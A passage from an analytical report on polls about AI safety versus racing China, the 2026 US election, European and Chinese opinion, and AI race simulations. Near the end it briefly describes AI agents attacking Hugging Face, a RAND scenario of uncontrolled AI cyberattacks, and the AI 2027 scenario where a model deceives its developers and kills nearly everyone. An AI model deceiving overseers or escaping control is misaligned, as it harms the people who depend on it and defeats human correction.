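| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | No mention | 76% | 12% | 11% |

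The Axios Harris and Fox News polls are the easiest to compare because both divided nearly everyone between two answers. Mentioning China as a reason for speed made no visible difference. Support for caution was much lower in the Napolitan poll, where the question included the claim that the United States could lose its lead because of strict rules. But the question also replaced a "careful approach" with "strict government regulations" and was about risks instead of preferences, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from mentioning China. Even with this wording, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%.

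America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people the same question twice in 2024. After they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%. Half still wanted limits on American development. The change may overstate the warning's effect, because people who see the question again after hearing a warning can guess which answer the pollster expects to change.

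A foreign threat can also make caution more popular. In a July 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports regulation, reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. Both options promised some protection from foreign threats, so the result is weak evidence that voters don't care about competition, but it suggests that they worry about hostile use of AI as well as dominance.

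A better test would randomly assign people to see a version of the question that mentions China or one that doesn't. If 1,000 people saw each version, a difference of about four percentage points would usually be enough to rule out chance. No published experiment seems to have done this for the choice between safety rules and speed.

A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe comes closest to testing whether mentioning China changes people's views on AI policy. Everyone read that the United States and China might be starting an AI arms race, and some also read a nationalist argument, a warning about the race or an appeal to common humanity. On average, people agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Every version mentioned China, so the experiment cannot show how people answer when a pollster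 leaves it out.

More recent polls on cooperation give mixed results. Fox News (2026) reports that in May 2026, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and about six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. A year earlier, Gallup found that only 14% favoured developing AI independently, but the alternatives it offered were partnerships with "allies and friendly countries", and an agreement with China would presumably have less support.

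### How much people value the lead

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% gave a score of at least 6 and 37% gave a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) says that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a must-win contest. This conclusion is too strong, since the survey did not ask what people would give up to win.

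The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, while another 34% called it somewhat important. The total, 77%, is close to Gallup's 79%. Most Americans want their country to lead, but many don't consider it an urgent concern.

Many people are also wrong about which country is ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them equal, and 33% were unsure. Most measurements put American models months ahead. If voters knew this, some might feel that the country could safely be more cautious, while others might want to protect the lead.

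### What voters did with their worries

Voters may want caution on AI without voting for it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

AI seemed to matter more to voters by November. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. NBC planned interviews by phone, online and at more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) put the expected total at more than 75,000 voters.

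The question was ambiguous, and a large sample doesn't fix that. The count would include both someone angry about the electricity used by a nearby data centre and someone who wanted faster AI development. The two polls also measured different things, since a voter can give AI a lot of weight without ranking it above the cost of living. The Democratic victory was therefore not clearly a vote for stricter rules on frontier models. In September's AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

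Hashim and colleagues report that Transformer published a poll in early December finding that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This fits the other results, but it doesn't show how long voters think a slowdown should last or whether they think it should continue if China refuses to join. In the same series of articles, Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that his party should offer safeguards that still let America move fast.

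### Opinion in Europe and China

From 13 to 15 September 2026, Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. It asked whether AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or work on more powerful systems should continue because of the benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 30% and 40% in each country wanted to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others in return for safer AI.

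That is an easier sacrifice for Europeans, because they have few frontier developers to slow down. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were more divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against, according to a Ukrainian summary of Public First's poll. Almost half said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. They may not be the same people who supported the pause.

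People can want AI to slow down and still feel positive about it. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative.

There is much less data on China. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study from early 2023 in which 86% of Chinese respondents were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% of Americans. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans expected AI products to do more good than harm. Online surveys in China tend to reach mostly urban and educated people, who may also hesitate to criticise their government. Neither survey asked whether China should accept slower development while the United States pressed on. Beijing might slow down without much public resistance, but these figures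 show no sign of public pressure to do so.

### Playing out the race

American policy specialists also say they want more regulation. In Povaddo's *THE TIPPING POINT IS HERE* (2026), a survey of 301 policy experts in the United States and Europe, 92% of the Americans supported stronger rules. Simulations test whether similar experts would keep that view under pressure.

The best-documented series is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. They choose policies and research projects, sometimes secretly, and facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes the patterns facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

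In the simulations, races were common and destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them. Weak cybersecurity and sudden crises could change which team was ahead. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete, and were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several rounds and agreed on ways to verify a treaty. These findings come from the facilitators' experience, so they are not a reliable measure of how often players raced.

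Some of these results follow from the rules. The designers assumed that AI could become powerful enough to transform the world, and they gave the teams reasons to compete for it. If a game's rules make unsafe AI catastrophic, the game will show that racing is dangerous, much as a formal model does. But the designers didn't decide how the players would behave, so the players' agreements are some evidence against the claim that rivals can never cooperate. However, players who break a promise don't risk their jobs or their country's security, and volunteers may worry about AI more than the officials they play.

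RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a format it developed in the 1990s for nuclear emergencies, in which players deal with a future crisis and then discuss what the government should have done beforehand. In Robot Insurgency, a scenario RAND described in 2025, players act as senior American national security officials during cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controls. Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible, because retaliating against China would be a disaster if the attacker were runaway software.

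The exercise is useful preparation for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which at first did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It also supports the case for the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. It provides little evidence about whether the same officials would have accepted a slower pace before the crisis, because it begins after control has failed.

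The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. One player usually represents the AI systems, so a team can lose to its own AI as well as to its rival. In the published scenario, Chinese developers are only about two months behind when American researchers find signs that their best model is deceiving them. If the Americans carry on for fear of losing, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, but if they slow down to build a safer system, they keep control. The writers chose both endings, so the scenario illustrates how a small lead could discourage caution but is not evidence of how likely either ending is.

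Designers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time. They could, for example, tell half of the groups that China was three months behind and the other half that it was a year behind, then count how many in each half cut their safety work. They would need many games. With 43 games split between the two versions, the share of groups cutting safety work would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before designers could be reasonably confident that the difference was not due to chance. Even then, the results would show only how people respond to a lead and would not help estimate how likely the real technology is to escape control.
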